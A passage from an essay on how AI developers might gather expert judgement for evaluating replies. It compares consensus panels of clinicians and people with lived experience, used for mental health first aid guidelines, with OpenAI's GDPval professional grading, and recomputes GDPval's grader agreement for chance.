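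Projects of this kind usually require each panel to endorse a statement separately, often with at least 80% agreement. If the Brazilian researchers had pooled all 52 people, a statement would have needed 42 votes, which could have come from all 28 professionals and only 14 of the 24 people with experience of psychosis (58%). With separate panels, at least 20 of those 24 have to agree.

People who have had psychosis know things that few psychiatrists do, such as which well-meant remarks frightened them. They don't necessarily know which remarks prevent a crisis, but professionals often have no trials to go on either. Those who join a panel are well enough to answer long questionnaires, so they may not represent people who are still very ill. *Redevelopment of mental health first aid guidelines for substance use problems* included a further group, people who had supported someone else, and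 its participants still reached consensus.

OpenAI had clinicians write and rate replies for its mental health work. People who have had psychosis might have questioned its published reply about the aircraft, which flatly contradicts the user's belief. The English-language first aid guidelines on psychosis advise against arguing with someone about a delusion. The reply also acknowledges the user's fear, so it isn't completely opposed to the guidelines, but a panel of clinicians and people who have had psychosis would have had to discuss the difference.

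The advice also changes from place to place. *Development of mental health first-aid guidelines for a person after a potentially traumatic event* describes how panels in Argentina and Chile adapted statements that Australians had rated in 2019. The panels kept the essentials, added more on what to do at the scene, and put more weight on accepting the limits of what a non-professional can do and less on self-care. It's unclear how much of the difference is cultural and how much would appear with any new panel. Results also differed when Nello and colleagues gave two random panels the same statements. None of these ratings measure whether the advice helps the person in distress.

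### Paying professionals to compare documents

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of office work, shows how a developer can obtain expert judgements in many fields at once. OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations, including law and finance, to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks. Education isn't one of the test's nine sectors. Each professional needed at least four years' experience (the average was 14) and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task then went through an average of five reviews.

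For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared a model's document with a human's without knowing which was which. They also wrote out their reasons. OpenAI reports 71% agreement between graders, but this isn't the share of identical verdicts. A grader's verdict *H* is 1 if the model's document is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's is better, and the agreement between two graders is

1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|.

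Two graders therefore get half credit if one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Graders would score 50% if they ignored ties and tossed a coin, and 56% if they chose among all three verdicts at random. Correcting the exact figure of 70.8% for chance, as kappa does, gives 0.42 with the first baseline or 0.34 with the second. The result would be lower still for models that nearly always lose, because graders would then often agree by chance. Professionals in these fields seem to agree about as well as HealthBench's physicians did (roughly 0.38), although the tasks were very different.

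An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, five points below the professionals' own rate of agreement. After the same correction, its agreement is a quarter to a third lower than theirs. It also did worse on documents from OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because models tend to rate their own output higher.

GDPval recruits more carefully than most medical projects, but it has no procedure for deciding what a good answer is. Each grader applies a personal standard, and nobody has to resolve disagreements. That suits its purpose, which is to measure how often a model's work beats a professional's. Grading took at least 1,980 hours per model, because each model produced three documents per task, three people graded each document, and each comparison took over an hour. A panel could make about 23 decisions in the same number of hours, at the earlier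 estimate of 84 hours each. Those decisions would still apply to the next model, but graders would have to do the comparisons again.

### When the experts have a stake, or no standing

In some fields, experts benefit from a particular answer. If a tenant asks how to recover a $900 deposit, a panel of lawyers might well agree that the reply should tell her to hire a lawyer. At $300 an hour, three hours' work would cost as much as the deposit. The lawyers could vote this way without being greedy, since they mostly see the cases that went wrong. Financial advisers who earn commission would have a similar conflict over whether a saver needs an adviser. Urologists have the same conflict over PSA tests, but their advice can be checked against trials. Without trials, preventing bias depends more on who sits on the panel. Half of the seats on the deposit panel could go to tenants, landlords and staff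 of free advice centres, and the developer could publish each group's ratings separately.

Other fields have no body whose verdict people would accept. No institute restates the principles of good management or of raising teenagers, and a developer can't give a panel that authority by appointing it. Even the American Law Institute accepts that it has "no special authority to make major innovations in matters of public policy" and that any authority it does have comes from drafting the law precisely and consistently.

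A panel in a field with few trials can still agree on what a reply should ask. If a manager asks whether to dismiss someone whose work is poor, experienced managers and employees may never agree on the answer, but they could probably agree that the reply should ask whether the employee knows there's a problem, whether illness might explain it, and what the contract and local law require before a dismissal.
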